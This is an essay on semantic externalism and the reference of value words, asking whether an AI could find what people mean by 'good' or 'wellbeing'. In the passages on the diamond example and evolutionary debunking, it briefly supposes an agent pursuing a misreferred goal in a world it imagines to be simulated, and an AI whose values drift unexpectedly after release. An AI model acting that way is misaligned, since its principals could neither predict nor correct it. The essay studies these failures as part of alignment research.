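# Semantic externalism and the reference of value words: can an AI find what people mean by "good"?

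## How a word can refer to something its users describe wrongly

Semantic externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the minds of the people who use it. Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, and Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), developed the view for names and for words such as "water", "gold" and "tiger". If they are right, people can refer to a thing while holding mostly false beliefs about it. Philosophers have since asked whether the same is true of value words such as "good", "wrong", "fair" and "wellbeing", which people use to evaluate things or guide choices.

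The question matters to anyone who gives instructions to an AI. Suppose a principal, meaning the person on whose behalf an AI acts, asks it to promote people's wellbeing, but has a partly false theory that equates wellbeing with comfort and leaves out, say, friendship. The principal may have asked for comfort, since that is what they had in mind. Or they may have asked for wellbeing itself, friendship included, in which case an AI that studied the matter could come to know better than the principal what the instruction was about. Or "wellbeing" may not pick out anything definite enough to decide between the two. Which of these is true depends on what connects a word to its referent, the thing, kind or property that it picks out.

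### Descriptivism and its trouble with error

Descriptivism is the view that a word refers to whatever fits the description its users associate with it. In the simplest version, a speaker associates "Cicero" with "the man who first denounced Catiline", and the name refers to whoever did that. A more careful version uses a cluster of descriptions, some more important than others. The name refers to the one object that fits most of them, with the important ones counting for more. If no single object does, the name refers to nothing. Descriptivism would imply that "wellbeing", as the principal uses it, refers to comfort.

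Kripke objects that people can use a name to refer to someone even when they know too little to identify him or are wrong about him. Most people who use the name "Cicero" know only that he was a famous Roman orator, and they need not suppose that Rome had just one. Someone may know of Richard Feynman only that he was a physicist. Neither description singles anyone out, yet these speakers do refer to Cicero and to Feynman. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Imagine that a man named Schmidt really did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. Descriptivism implies that when these people say "Gödel", they are talking about Schmidt. Surely they are talking about Gödel and saying something false about him. Giuseppe Peano is a real example. People tend to know him as the discoverer of the axioms of arithmetic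 that bear his name, and although the credit apparently belongs to Richard Dedekind, nobody concludes that "Peano" is a name for Dedekind.

A descriptivist can switch to a safer description, such as "the man to whom people attribute the incompleteness proof". Kripke replies that this is circular, because if everyone in a community used "Gödel" to refer to the man to whom the community attributes the proof, there would be no particular man for anyone to attribute it to.

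Some words do refer to whatever fits a description, as descriptivists say. The London police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed certain murders. If Urbain Le Verrier named Neptune before anyone had seen it, he used the name for whichever planet was disturbing the orbits of certain others. Raatikainen (2020), in *In Defense of Semantic Externalism*, points out that externalists never denied this. They claim that what is in a speaker's mind sometimes fails to determine what a word refers to, which is compatible with many exceptions. So the Gödel case does not by itself show anything about "wellbeing", which might be more like "Jack the Ripper".

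### Names and chains of speakers

Kripke's own account begins with an initial baptism, in which someone gives a thing its name, usually in its presence, as parents name a baby. The name then passes from speaker to speaker, and each new speaker intends to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone at the far end of the chain refers to Feynman because it leads back to him, even if they have forgotten who told them about him. A person who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark has a causal link to the emperor but starts a new chain, because they don't intend to use the name for him.

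He offered this as a better picture than the descriptivist's but denied that it was a complete theory. For instance, "Santa Claus" may go back to a real saint, though children who use the name do not refer to him. Others developed the picture into the causal theory of reference, on which a word refers to what its use is causally connected to in the right way. Michael Devitt proposed that both the baptism and later face-to-face uses anchor a word. Raatikainen explains that this lets a word change its referent. If aliens secretly replaced all the water on Earth with another liquid, "water" would presumably come to refer to the new liquid eventually, which would be impossible if the baptism alone fixed the referent.

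Kripke's account also covers how names work when we talk about what might have been. If Aristotle was the last great philosopher of antiquity, then whether "Aristotle was fond of dogs" would have been true had history gone differently depends on whether that same man would have been fond of dogs, even if someone else would have been the last great philosopher. A rigid designator is an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible world (every way things might have gone) where it refers at all. Names are rigid, unlike most descriptions, so a description can fix what a name refers to without giving the name's meaning. If "wellbeing" is also rigid, a principal could introduce it as "what my most contented friends have" and still use it for that same thing when imagining those friends living without it.

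### Twin Earth

Putnam used a thought experiment to make this case for words that name kinds of stuff. He imagines Twin Earth, a planet like Earth in nearly every respect. Its people speak English, but the liquid that fills their lakes, falls as rain and quenches their thirst is not H2O. It has a long and complicated formula, which he shortens to XYZ, and under normal conditions nobody could tell the two liquids apart. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" means the same in both places, but after some chemistry they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

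In 1750, no one on either planet knew the chemical makeup of the liquid they called "water". Oscar, on Earth, had an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, with the same beliefs, feelings and thoughts. Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" already referred to H2O and his duplicate's to XYZ. Since their minds match and their referents differ, the state of a speaker's mind does not determine what the speaker refers to.

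Everything here rests on the claim about 1750, and the support for it is an account of how people teach the word. Someone points to a glass and says "this is water". The teacher takes it for granted that the glass contains the same liquid as most of what people nearby call "water"; if it contains gin, the lesson does not count. Otherwise the learner acquires a standard, which is to be the same liquid as this. Whether two samples are the same liquid is a question for investigation, the investigation may take a very long time, and new findings can overturn any verdict. The resulting rule covers every possible world *W* and anything *x* in it:

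*x* is water in *W* if and only if *x* is the same liquid as the stuff we call "water" in the actual world.

The closing phrase, "in the actual world", makes "water" rigid. If the local samples are H2O, then nothing else is water in any possible world. So a necessary truth can be one that people have to discover by experiment.

Speakers also depend on one another for what their words refer to. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly alike. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he deferred to people who could tell the trees apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour, and compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate. Philosophers had thought of words as tools that one person can use alone, like a hammer. Raatikainen thinks that reference depends on a word's earlier users and not on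 today's experts, but on either account the individual's description does not determine what the word refers to.

The most popular reply is that in 1750 "water" covered both liquids. Raatikainen objects that chemists would then have changed the word's meaning just when they seemed to be learning about water. He also cites Kim Sterelny's version of the story, in which each planet's liquid is toxic to the other planet's people, and nobody is tempted to say that our word "water" covers the poison.

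Another worry is that speakers may not intend a thing's hidden nature to settle whether a word applies to it. Putnam considers a piece of metal that Archimedes would have called gold but modern chemists would not. If we showed Archimedes that the piece melts or conducts differently from the rest of his gold, and explained why, he would agree that it had never been gold. This seems right about gold, but it is an empirical claim about what speakers would accept, and it has to be made separately for each kind of word. A principal who hears that wellbeing is not what they thought it was may agree, as Archimedes would, or may say that the AI is now talking about something else.

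### What makes a kind natural

"The same liquid as this" is a usable standard only if there is a suitable similarity between things in the world. Water and gold are natural kinds, categories whose members share an underlying nature that does not depend on human convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) contrasts samples of zinc with an arbitrary group made up of Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar. Culinary vegetables fall in between, because the grouping reflects what cooks want. Philosophers commonly expect the members of a natural kind to share natural properties, to let us infer facts about some members from others, and to figure in laws of nature. Some also require sharp boundaries, such as the one between chlorine, with seventeen protons, and argon, with eighteen.

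These tests suit chemistry better than they suit anything people value. In *Natural Kinds*, Khalidi (2023) takes "natural" to mean roughly the opposite of "arbitrary", which leaves room for real kinds in the social world, possibly including wellbeing. But Ian Hacking argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people, unlike electrons, notice how others classify them and change their behaviour in response, which changes the category itself. Conventionalists go further and hold that no classification follows nature's own divisions. On this view, scientists are like American and British butchers, who cut up the same cow along different lines.

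Even a realist must admit that the things a word applies to sometimes share no single underlying nature. The word "jade" turned out to apply to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different compositions. Some diseases, unlike tuberculosis, are only clusters of symptoms with no single cause. Putnam allows for such cases. If H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, he says, there would have been two kinds of water. Where the samples have no common structure at all, superficial features determine what the word refers to, much as a descriptivist would expect. If the things people call "wellbeing" have nothing in common beneath the surface, an AI that looks for the hidden nature of wellbeing will find none.

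A single tiger is also a mammal, a predator and a striped animal, so pointing at it does not settle which of these kinds a word refers to. Philosophers call this the qua problem. Raatikainen favours an answer from Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher, on which people introduce a kind word with a range of samples, a range of contrasting non-samples and some observable properties, and conjecture that one underlying property helps to cause all of those observable properties. The word then refers to whatever has the underlying property, though it may refer to nothing if the conjecture is wrong. This still leaves some choice about what the word refers to because, as Putnam says, which properties are important depends on people's interests. "Water" may mean the pure compound in one conversation and the contents of Lake Michigan in another.

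### Why value words are a harder case

People in 1750 could agree about which lakes contained water, but people who use the word "just" disagree about what counts as an example. One person may regard a war as clearly just while another regards the same war as clearly a crime. There is also no expert on justice to whom all sides would defer, as they would to a metallurgist about metals.

Value words also guide action. Someone who calls an act wrong normally counts that against doing it, whereas calling a liquid "water" commits nobody to drinking it. This makes the Twin Earth argument harder to apply to value words. When the inhabitants of two planets use "water" for different liquids, it is easy to say that they are talking about different things. That is much harder to say in Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment in which the inhabitants of both planets use "wrong" to forbid and condemn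 acts, but different properties regulate their use of the word.

An older argument points the same way. G. E. Moore held in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that goodness is simple and unanalysable, and he accused hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham, among others, of a "naturalistic fallacy", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* recounts. His argument applies to any definition of "good" in natural terms, such as "pleasant". A person who understands both words can still meaningfully ask whether something pleasant is good. Moore thought that if the definition were correct, this question would be as idle as asking whether what is pleasant is pleasant.

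Externalism makes the open question argument much weaker. A competent speaker in the late eighteenth century could sensibly ask whether water was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, and it was. An open question shows that people attach different ideas to two expressions, but not that the expressions have different referents. This reply may not answer the whole argument, though. McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, notes that its most influential defences now appeal to the practical role of ethical concepts in deliberation, which naturalists find hard to explain. Once we know a substance's chemistry, little remains of the question whether it is water. But "Is it good?" can stay open even when we know all the facts, because a person who answers it is partly deciding what to do. Moore did not explain his argument this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the explanation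 to later non-cognitivists, who followed David Hume in taking moral judgements to be motivating in themselves.

The referents of some value words seem easier to identify than those of others. "Good", "wrong" and "ought" are thin, meaning that they evaluate a thing and convey almost nothing else about it. "Cruel", "brave" and "generous" are thick, because they describe as well as evaluate. Calling an act cruel condemns it and also conveys, roughly, that someone caused suffering and was indifferent to it or enjoyed it. Most people can agree on some examples of cruelty, so teaching a thick word is closer to teaching "water" by pointing at a glass of it. "Wellbeing" probably belongs somewhere in the middle. Philosophers dispute, though, whether the descriptive part of a thick word can be separated from the evaluation. If it can't, a learner who did not share the evaluation might classify every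 familiar example of cruelty correctly and still get new ones wrong.

### The diamond example

AI researchers came upon a related problem when they tried to write down goals. They use "ontology" to mean the set of objects, properties and variables that a planning agent uses to model the world. *Ontology identification problem*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, asks how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. This goal was chosen because diamond seemed easy to define precisely, as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

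Suppose that programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei build an agent to make diamond. Its goal is to maximise the number of carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours, and every hypothesis it can consider describes a universe of indivisible atoms. When it runs experiments in the real universe, the sensible conclusion would be that carbon atoms had nuclei with six protons all along, and the agent could carry on making diamond. It cannot reach that conclusion, because none of its hypotheses contains protons. The simplest explanation available to it is a universe of indivisible atoms in which an enormous computer simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that imaginary computer, and we cannot predict what it would do as a result.

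de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gave the general problem its name: an ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces its ontology and its goal is no longer well defined in the new one. His example is an agent that must hold a region at a certain temperature, understood as the motion of atoms, and that then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic. He proposed to translate the goal through whatever mapping lets each model best predict the other, and tried this out on a toy corridor that turns out to have five positions where the agent had believed in four.

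The diamond agent's goal refers in the way descriptivists say words do, by picking out whatever fits a description. The programmers' description of carbon fits nothing in the real world, so the goal does not refer to real diamonds. An externalist would say that the programmers were referring to carbon anyway, just as Archimedes referred to gold without knowing its atomic structure. The hope is that designers could likewise tie an AI's goal to the thing itself, so that the goal would still refer to it even if the AI's ontology changed or had never resembled theirs. That would be easier if different ontologies shared some structure, such as natural latents, which are hidden variables that explain how parts of the data are related and that a learner can infer from any one of those parts.

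A commenter on the Arbital article objects that the example is artificial because nobody should write a goal directly into a fixed model of physics. The commenter argues that an agent that had learned the word "diamond" from experience would revise its beliefs about diamonds along with its other beliefs. The objection seems sound against the hand-written goal, but it assumes that the agent's learning had connected the word to diamonds. For "wellbeing", it is in doubt whether learning would make that connection.

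A second difficulty remains even if the agent handles the first change of ontology well. Once it knows about neutrons, it will come across carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and it will have to decide whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond. The answer matters little in this case, but Arbital compares the question to whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who comes to think of persons in terms of brain regions and cognitive abilities, rather than as indivisible wholes, has to decide which combinations of these to care about. Interests determine only which sense of "water" is meant, but for "person" or "wellbeing" the interests are the principal's values, so an AI that settles the borderline cases is settling part of what it was asked to find out.

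Philosophers have developed four main answers to the question of what fixes a value word's referent when its users describe it wrongly. This question belongs to metasemantics, the study of what makes words refer to what they do. The causal regulation view, which is closest to the treatment of "water", holds that a value word refers to the property that tends, over time, to cause what people say with the word to be roughly true of that property. According to reference magnetism, when several candidates fit the use of a word about equally well, the word refers to the most natural of them. A third view starts from what distinguishes value words and holds that a word's practical role, the part it plays in deciding, intending, praising and blaming, fixes its referent. The fourth is an idealised form of descriptivism, on which a value word refers to whatever fits the description its users would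 reach if they reflected well and corrected their mistakes.

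## The view that value words refer to whatever regulates their use

Nobody ever pointed at a sample of goodness and named it "good", so it is hard to see how Kripke's account of baptisms could apply to value words. Richard Boyd, David Brink and Nicholas Sturgeon developed a causal account that needs no baptism. Philosophers call their position Cornell realism, after the university where they developed it in the mid-1980s (*Moral Diversity and Causally Powerful Moral Properties in Cornell Realism*). It holds that goodness is a natural property, of the kind psychologists and historians study, and that people learn about it much as they learn about anything else. Boyd added a theory of reference in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). He aimed to show that the position was plausible and did not claim to have proved it.

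### Boyd's condition

Boyd's condition for a word *t* to refer to a kind or property *k* is roughly this:

A term *t* refers to *k* if and only if there are causal mechanisms that tend, over time, to make what people say with *t* approximately true of *k*.

When this holds, *k* regulates the use of *t*. The mechanisms are fairly ordinary. People can recognise *k*, at least in easy cases, they hand down some roughly true beliefs about it, and they defer to those who know more. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* gives a simpler version, on which our beliefs tend to become truer of the property because we interact with it.

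A tendency towards truth is compatible with serious mistakes. Newton's followers were badly wrong about the structure of space and time, but Boyd says they were still talking about mass and momentum. However, he requires that using the word give people significant access to *k* and not to other kinds, which will cause problems later.

Boyd's account departs from Kripke's and Putnam's, as Geirsson (2005) points out in *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*. Kripke and Putnam rely on a chain of speakers who intend to keep the same referent, while Boyd relies on the causal connections through which people gain knowledge. An investigator could therefore look for the referent of "good" by studying what corrects people's use of the word, without knowing how the word began.

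### Goodness as a cluster

Water has a chemical formula, but goodness does not seem to have anything similar. Boyd replies that many genuine kinds also lack a formula. He calls them homeostatic property clusters, by analogy with the way a body keeps its temperature steady. In such a cluster, several properties tend to occur together, either because some of them make the others more likely or because an underlying process maintains them all.

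Health is his simplest example. Someone in good health usually has energy, sleeps well, recovers quickly from injury and resists infection, and each of these helps to sustain the others. When a person has only some of them, medical research can sometimes settle whether that person is healthy, occasionally with a surprising answer, but in other cases there is no answer. If a statistical study still needed a sharp line, researchers would try to draw it so as not to favour any of the treatments being compared, which suggests that the line would be their own invention.

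Biological species work the same way. The members of a species share features of anatomy, physiology and behaviour, though imperfectly, and some biologists think that interbreeding holds these features together. When one species gives rise to another, intermediate populations don't clearly belong to either. A definition that sorted every animal into one species or the other would hide these intermediate cases, which evolutionary theory predicts.

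Boyd suggests that goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs. Besides physical and medical needs, he thinks these probably include love and friendship, cooperation with others, control over one's own life, art and intellectual life, and recreation. In moderation, these goods support one another. Certain attitudes and practices also help hold them together, probably including mutual respect, democracy, education and rules of courtesy. An action, a policy or a character trait is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or sustains what holds them together. Boyd compares balancing these goods to designing a car, where economy, comfort and performance can conflict but a good design achieves a fair amount of each.

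Boyd insists that finding out what belongs in the cluster is a difficult empirical question, not a matter of a philosopher drawing up a list. Boyd (1991) later makes the same claim about social kinds in general, arguing that if a kind is important for explaining and predicting things, the causal structure of the world, rather than convention, determines its definition.

For goodness to regulate anything, it has to be a cause. Gilbert Harman argued that we can explain why someone makes a moral judgement without mentioning any moral facts. Sturgeon replied that we often cite moral facts as causes, for instance when we say Hitler did what he did because he was depraved. Boyd's cluster makes this kind of reply easier to accept, because if goodness excludes hunger, loneliness and lack of freedom, it is easy to see how they could lead people to complain that something is bad.

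### Changing one's mind about the same thing

Imagine a kingdom whose people believe that "good" means "in accordance with God's will", and that God wills them to obey the king, so they call obedience good. They also say that it is good to share food in a hard winter and bad for children to grow up without friends, and they would still say so whatever the priests told them. Later, some towns elect councils. The townspeople discover that they care about having a say, and that they trust their neighbours more when everyone has one. Other towns copy them. After a few generations, most people in the kingdom think absolute monarchy is bad.

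On Boyd's view, the people and their descendants were talking about the same cluster of human goods, though they described goodness differently. That cluster had regulated the word "good" from the start, through the judgements about food and friendship, and people learned something new about it from the elections. The earlier generation had a false theory of goodness, much as biologists before Darwin had a false theory of species but still learned a great deal about species. If "good" had instead referred to whatever fitted people's description of it, the earlier generation would have been referring to what God wills, or to nothing if there is no God, and their descendants would have been talking about something else.

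Boyd thinks that real history has gone somewhat like this. In his view, nobody could have understood how democracy supports the other human goods until the first limited democracies existed. Only then could people see how deeply wrong slavery was. He treats such changes as experiments that societies carry out on themselves, usually without meaning to.

In an addendum to the essay, he proposes that the cluster of properties that defines goodness can gain or lose members over time, just as a species can evolve and remain the same species. An AI that had correctly worked out what "good" referred to might therefore have to keep checking whether the cluster had changed.

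### The open question, and what an AI could study

Cornell realists can answer Moore's open question for "good" just as externalists answer it for "water". Boyd thinks goodness is probably a physical property, but denies that "good" has any definition a competent speaker could recognise as true just by thinking about it.

The newer version of the argument appeals to the practical role of moral judgements, which Boyd explains by sympathy. We find out how well other people are doing largely by imagining ourselves in their place, and doing so usually makes us care about them. Someone indifferent to goodness probably lacks sympathy, and so will usually be bad at telling what is good. But this is only a fact about human psychology. Boyd says that a non-human mind could understand the facts about goodness, perhaps by relying on a powerful theory of human psychology, and be entirely indifferent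 to them. If he is right, an AI could learn what "good" refers to without coming to want to promote it.

The view gives such an AI a method. An AI that only asked people for their theories of wellbeing might hear a lot about comfort. An AI that studied what regulates the word would also look at when people take back what they have said. For example, people who retire to comfortable but isolated places might often say at first that they are doing well, and a year later that they were wrong. If loneliness explains the change, and similar corrections keep going in the same direction, that is evidence that friendship is part of what "wellbeing" refers to, even when the word is used by the principal who equates wellbeing with comfort. The AI would need a good understanding of why people say what they say, but it would not need to divide up the world the way the principal does.

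All this depends on human goods forming a cluster. Boyd acknowledges that his defence rests on optimistic empirical claims about the unity of human goods and how much the human sciences can discover. The view also implies that some questions about what is good have no answer, so an AI that needed an exact quantity to maximise would have to invent part of it.

Boyd's explanation of why rival moral theories mostly agree about real cases gives a further reason for caution. On his account, the theories give different weights to different goods, but this rarely matters because in practice the goods tend to occur together. It would matter more if they no longer did, and a powerful AI might bring that about, for instance by making it easy to be healthy and entertained without ever needing another person.

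### Many things regulate moral talk

Many things besides human needs influence what people call good. Moral talk helps groups coordinate, and people use it to raise their own status or lower someone else's. Natural selection presumably favoured some moral attitudes because they helped our ancestors have surviving children. Millum argues that a biological kind explains moral judgements well enough that we don't need moral kinds.

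So the qua problem arises for moral words too. When people call a feast good, the feast may be satisfying their hunger, sealing an alliance, showing off the host's rank and helping the host's children find spouses. Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, asks what makes the "motley crew" of things that influence a word's use instances of one relevant kind. Unlike the Moral Twin Earth objection, this problem for Boyd doesn't depend on imagining a second planet.

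Boyd cannot include every influence on a value word's use in the cluster of properties the word refers to. He discusses the example of the divine right of kings. In the sixteenth century, the interests of kings and aristocrats clearly influenced what people said about rights, but it would be odd to conclude that "rights" partly referred to those interests.

Boyd's answer is that a cause of moral talk is its referent only if the talk tends to become approximately true of it. Kings found the language of rights useful because people already used it, in other contexts, to discuss matters that affected their own needs. Without that connection, an appeal to the king's rights would have persuaded nobody. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* argues that critics tend to overlook this epistemic part of Boyd's theory. Geirsson may be one of them. He imagines explorers finding reptiles that look exactly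 like tigers, and says that Boyd would have to count them as tigers because the animals' appearance regulates the use of the word. But people also say that tigers are mammals and suckle their young, which would be false of the reptiles.

The requirement of approximate truth seems to rule out reproductive fitness and status as the referent of "good". People say that it is good to adopt an orphan or to give money in secret, and that a childless life can be a good one. These claims are reasonable if "good" refers to what meets human needs, but mostly false if it refers to what spreads one's genes or raises one's rank.

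Coordination is harder to rule out. Honesty, fairness and keeping promises help groups to coordinate and also help people to meet their needs, so most of what people say about these things is about equally true of both properties. But a custom can help a group to coordinate without meeting everyone's needs, for example when it keeps the peace but harms a despised minority, and those are the cases in which people disagree about what is good. According to reference magnetism, "good" would refer to the more natural of the two properties. Boyd would have to say which of the conflicting judgements are mistaken, which requires a theory of what goodness is.

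He accepts this, and says that scientific realists also have to rely on current physics and chemistry to explain how earlier scientists referred to atoms. The fair test, he says, is to compare whole packages of theory. That seems a reasonable defence of moral realism, but it makes the view less useful to an AI than it first appeared. The causes of moral talk would not be enough to identify the referent, and the AI would also need some moral theory of its own to interpret the evidence.

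Another way to choose among the causes is to ask what moral judgements are for. Teleosemantics takes this approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, its central claim is that what a representation represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. A thing's function here is usually what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for doing. In Ruth Millikan's version, the systems that use the representation matter most. A honeybee's dance sends other bees to a certain place, and going there normally gets them nectar only if nectar is there. The dance therefore represents nectar as being there.

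Harms (2000), in *Adaptation and moral realism*, argues that if morality is an adaptation, moral judgements have objective truth conditions in the same way, although these depend on the history of the species. Sinclair (2012), in *Metaethics, Teleosemantics and the Function of Moral Judgements*, argues that the function of moral judgement is to produce and sustain patterns of cooperation that benefit everyone involved. On his account, the judgement that an act is right describes the act as part of such a pattern and also directs people to perform it. This would favour coordination over wellbeing as the referent. It might also make reproductive fitness a candidate again, because Sinclair allows "benefit" to mean evolutionary benefit.

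*Bargaining and descriptive content* (Bergman, 2021) describes a simple case that poses a problem for Sinclair's account. Peter and Paul must keep a fire going and hunt for food to survive a cold night, and each would rather stay by the fire. Peter thinks it right that Paul should hunt, and Paul thinks it right that Peter should. Either arrangement is better for both men than starving, so both judgements are correct on that account, even though the two men cannot act on both.

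To avoid this, the account would have to say what distinguishes the judgement that normally prevails. The arrangement it favours might be fairer, easier to follow, closer to custom, or backed by powerful supporters. But which of these advantages wins on a given occasion depends on bargaining skill, bluff and luck. Bergman doubts that such outcomes have ever been regular enough for evolution to give moral judgements a definite subject matter. He concludes that on a teleosemantic view moral judgements describe nothing and are more like bids in a negotiation. He admits that the argument rests on his failure to think of a suitable regularity, so it is best read as a challenge to those who want to use function to find the referent.

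Functions are often indefinite even in much simpler animals. Kawczyński (2026), in *Biosemantics and Magnetism as Metametasemantic Theories*, discusses Karen Neander's example of a toad that snaps at anything small, long and moving lengthwise. In the toad's ancestral environment, most such things were food. The function of its visual system might be to detect food or to detect things with that shape and motion, and its evolutionary history fits both descriptions. Kawczyński argues that the facts of evolution still favour one interpretation, whether or not anyone can identify the function responsible. That might show the question has an answer, but an AI looking for the referent would need to know the answer.

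Deference to experts looks like a more practical solution. It works fairly well for "health", since most people will let a doctor correct them. Moral words are harder because they lack agreed experts, and Sayre-McCord adds that we do not think scientists should settle what these words refer to. A psychologist may convince us that a practice causes misery, but we change our minds about whether it is good only if we hold the moral view that misery matters. Sayre-McCord concludes that "good" refers to a moral kind, which need not match any kind in the sciences, and that we need moral theory to work out which of the many influences on the word belong together. On this view, an AI could still find the referent, but it would have to do moral philosophy to find it.

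According to Geirsson, Brink worried that if a word's history fixed its referent, people could settle moral disputes by finding out what the first speakers had meant to pick out. Brink proposed a version of causal regulation in which a property regulates a person's use of a moral word if, after the person had tested their moral beliefs against one another and made them coherent, their use of the word would depend on believing that things have that property. Geirsson objects that this makes the connection between words and the world too weak, because people with perfectly coherent beliefs can still be wrong about what is in front of them. Brink's version also comes close to the idealised form of descriptivism, because the speaker's improved opinions largely take over the role that causes had for Boyd in fixing reference.

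### If natural selection is the main regulator

Evolutionary debunking arguments use the origins of our values to cast doubt on them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You might still be right, but you no longer have any reason to think so. Similarly, if natural selection shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was true, then our values are unjustified.

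If selection is the main regulator of what people call good, Boyd's condition leaves two possibilities. Selection may have made moral talk approximately true of some property that helped our ancestors, such as loyalty within a group. In that case "good" refers to that property, and most people's moral beliefs are roughly correct, but an AI that promoted the property might be promoting hostility to outsiders. Alternatively, selection may have led people to say whatever was useful on each occasion. In that case their moral talk as a whole is not approximately true of any single property, and "good" refers to nothing.

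Boyd's view rules out the most extreme conclusion that Dale and Saad consider, that our values are deeply, universally and irremediably mistaken. On his view, "good" refers to a property only if what people say about goodness tends to become true of that property. This is not very reassuring, because the word could still refer to something that hardly anyone would want an AI to promote.

Boyd himself views selection much more favourably. He thinks we can recognise many of our own and other people's needs because creatures that could not do so would have fared badly. Chemistry had a less promising start, because early chemists guessed largely by luck that matter was made of particles. Boyd's argument is convincing for the needs of people our ancestors lived with and depended on, but less so for strangers and animals, whose needs our ancestors could often ignore without harm to themselves.

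Narrower debunking arguments focus on cases of that kind. Dale and Saad cite François Jaquet, who argues that our belief in the superior moral importance of humans comes from tribalism and is unjustified. Boyd could treat tribalism as he treats the interests of kings, as a source of error in talk about something else. But selection presumably produced sympathy as well as tribalism. To say that sympathy helps us recognize goodness and tribalism misleads us about it, we again need some idea of what goodness is.

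Dale and Saad's list of possible targets for aligning an AI includes whatever values the concept of good picks out. A designer who chose this target would rely on semantic externalism and leave the AI to find out what those values are. Dale and Saad point out that this does not escape a debunking argument against all of our values, since choosing the target is also a value judgement.

An AI that studied what regulates moral talk would inevitably encounter these debunking arguments, because the evolution of morality is part of that subject. Dale and Saad warn that if a system first meets them after its release, its values may change unexpectedly. Keeping the relevant information out of its training data would probably fail, since the premises are scattered through so much human writing, and a capable system might notice the gap and infer that someone had withheld information. Training it to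 accept only the good debunking arguments is also risky. A system that had learned to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice has tribal origins might go on to reject special concern for friends and family for the same reason. If Boyd is right that friendship is one of the goods that make up goodness, the system would then have discarded part of what it was trying to find.

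## The view that value words refer to the most natural candidate

Boyd could not determine from causes alone whether "good" refers to what meets people's needs or to what helps groups coordinate. If reference magnetism is correct, it refers to whichever of these properties is more natural. A property is natural in this sense to the extent that it marks a real division in the world rather than an arbitrary grouping. Having a negative electric charge is highly natural, but being fashionable is not, because a trench coat and a dinner party can both be fashionable and have little else in common. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, took the idea from Gary Merrill and used it to answer the much broader question of how words refer to anything in particular.

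### Why use does not settle reference

Putnam had raised that question in the late 1970s. He argued that if our words refer to whatever would make our best theory of the world true, then countless assignments of referents are equally correct, provided the theory is consistent and the world has enough things in it.

Sentences can stay true when their words change reference, as long as all the referents change together. Suppose we pair off everything in the world at random, then let each name refer to the partner of the thing it used to refer to, and each general word apply to the partners of the things it used to apply to. If Rex the dog's partner is a teapot, "Rex" now refers to the teapot and "dog" applies to it, so "Rex is a dog" is still true. Suikkanen (2017), in *Non-Naturalism and Reference*, gives a moral example. If "eating meat is wrong" is true, it stays true when "eating meat"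 refers to trench coats and "wrong" to being fashionable, as long as we make matching changes to the rest of the language.

An obvious reply is that trench coats do not cause anyone to talk about eating meat. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and that "cause" is as open to reinterpretation as any other word. He concluded that it makes no sense to suppose that an ideal theory, one that passed every possible test, might be false. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, compared the argument to a bomb that threatened to devastate realist philosophy. He agreed that we cannot create a further constraint on reference just by announcing one. But he argued that some constraint must hold, whether or not anyone has stated it, because our words do have fairly definite referents.

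That constraint might be causal, as Boyd thinks. Suikkanen objects that the qua problem would remain, because every causal chain has many links. Suppose a meal satisfies someone's hunger, which relaxes them, and they call the meal good. On another day a visit relieves someone's loneliness, which makes them smile, and they call the visit good. We can pick one link from each chain and define a patchwork property, such as being a case of relaxing after that meal or smiling after that visit, and so on for every occasion. This property is present each time a satisfied need leads someone to say "good". Boyd could reply that the patchwork does not really explain what people say. But the only evident reason it explains less is that it is less natural, so Boyd's account seems to need naturalness as well.

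### Balancing fit against naturalness

Lewis uses "property" for any class of things, however miscellaneous, so there are vastly more properties than any language could describe. Only a small minority make the things that have them resemble one another and affect what those things cause. Lewis calls these the natural properties and holds that they are the most eligible referents. On his view, a word refers to the candidate that best balances naturalness and fit with how people use the word.

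The standard illustration is "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone discovers it before the year 3000, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald found so far has been both green and grue, so our use of "green" up to now fits both properties. "Green" refers to green because grue is less natural. People can still refer to grue, as this paragraph does, but it takes deliberate effort. In the same way, someone who learns sums with small numbers means addition by "plus", not an operation that matches addition up to some huge number and gives 5 after that. Nothing in the learner's mind rules out the odd operation, but nothing favours it either, so Lewis thinks "plus" refers to addition by default.

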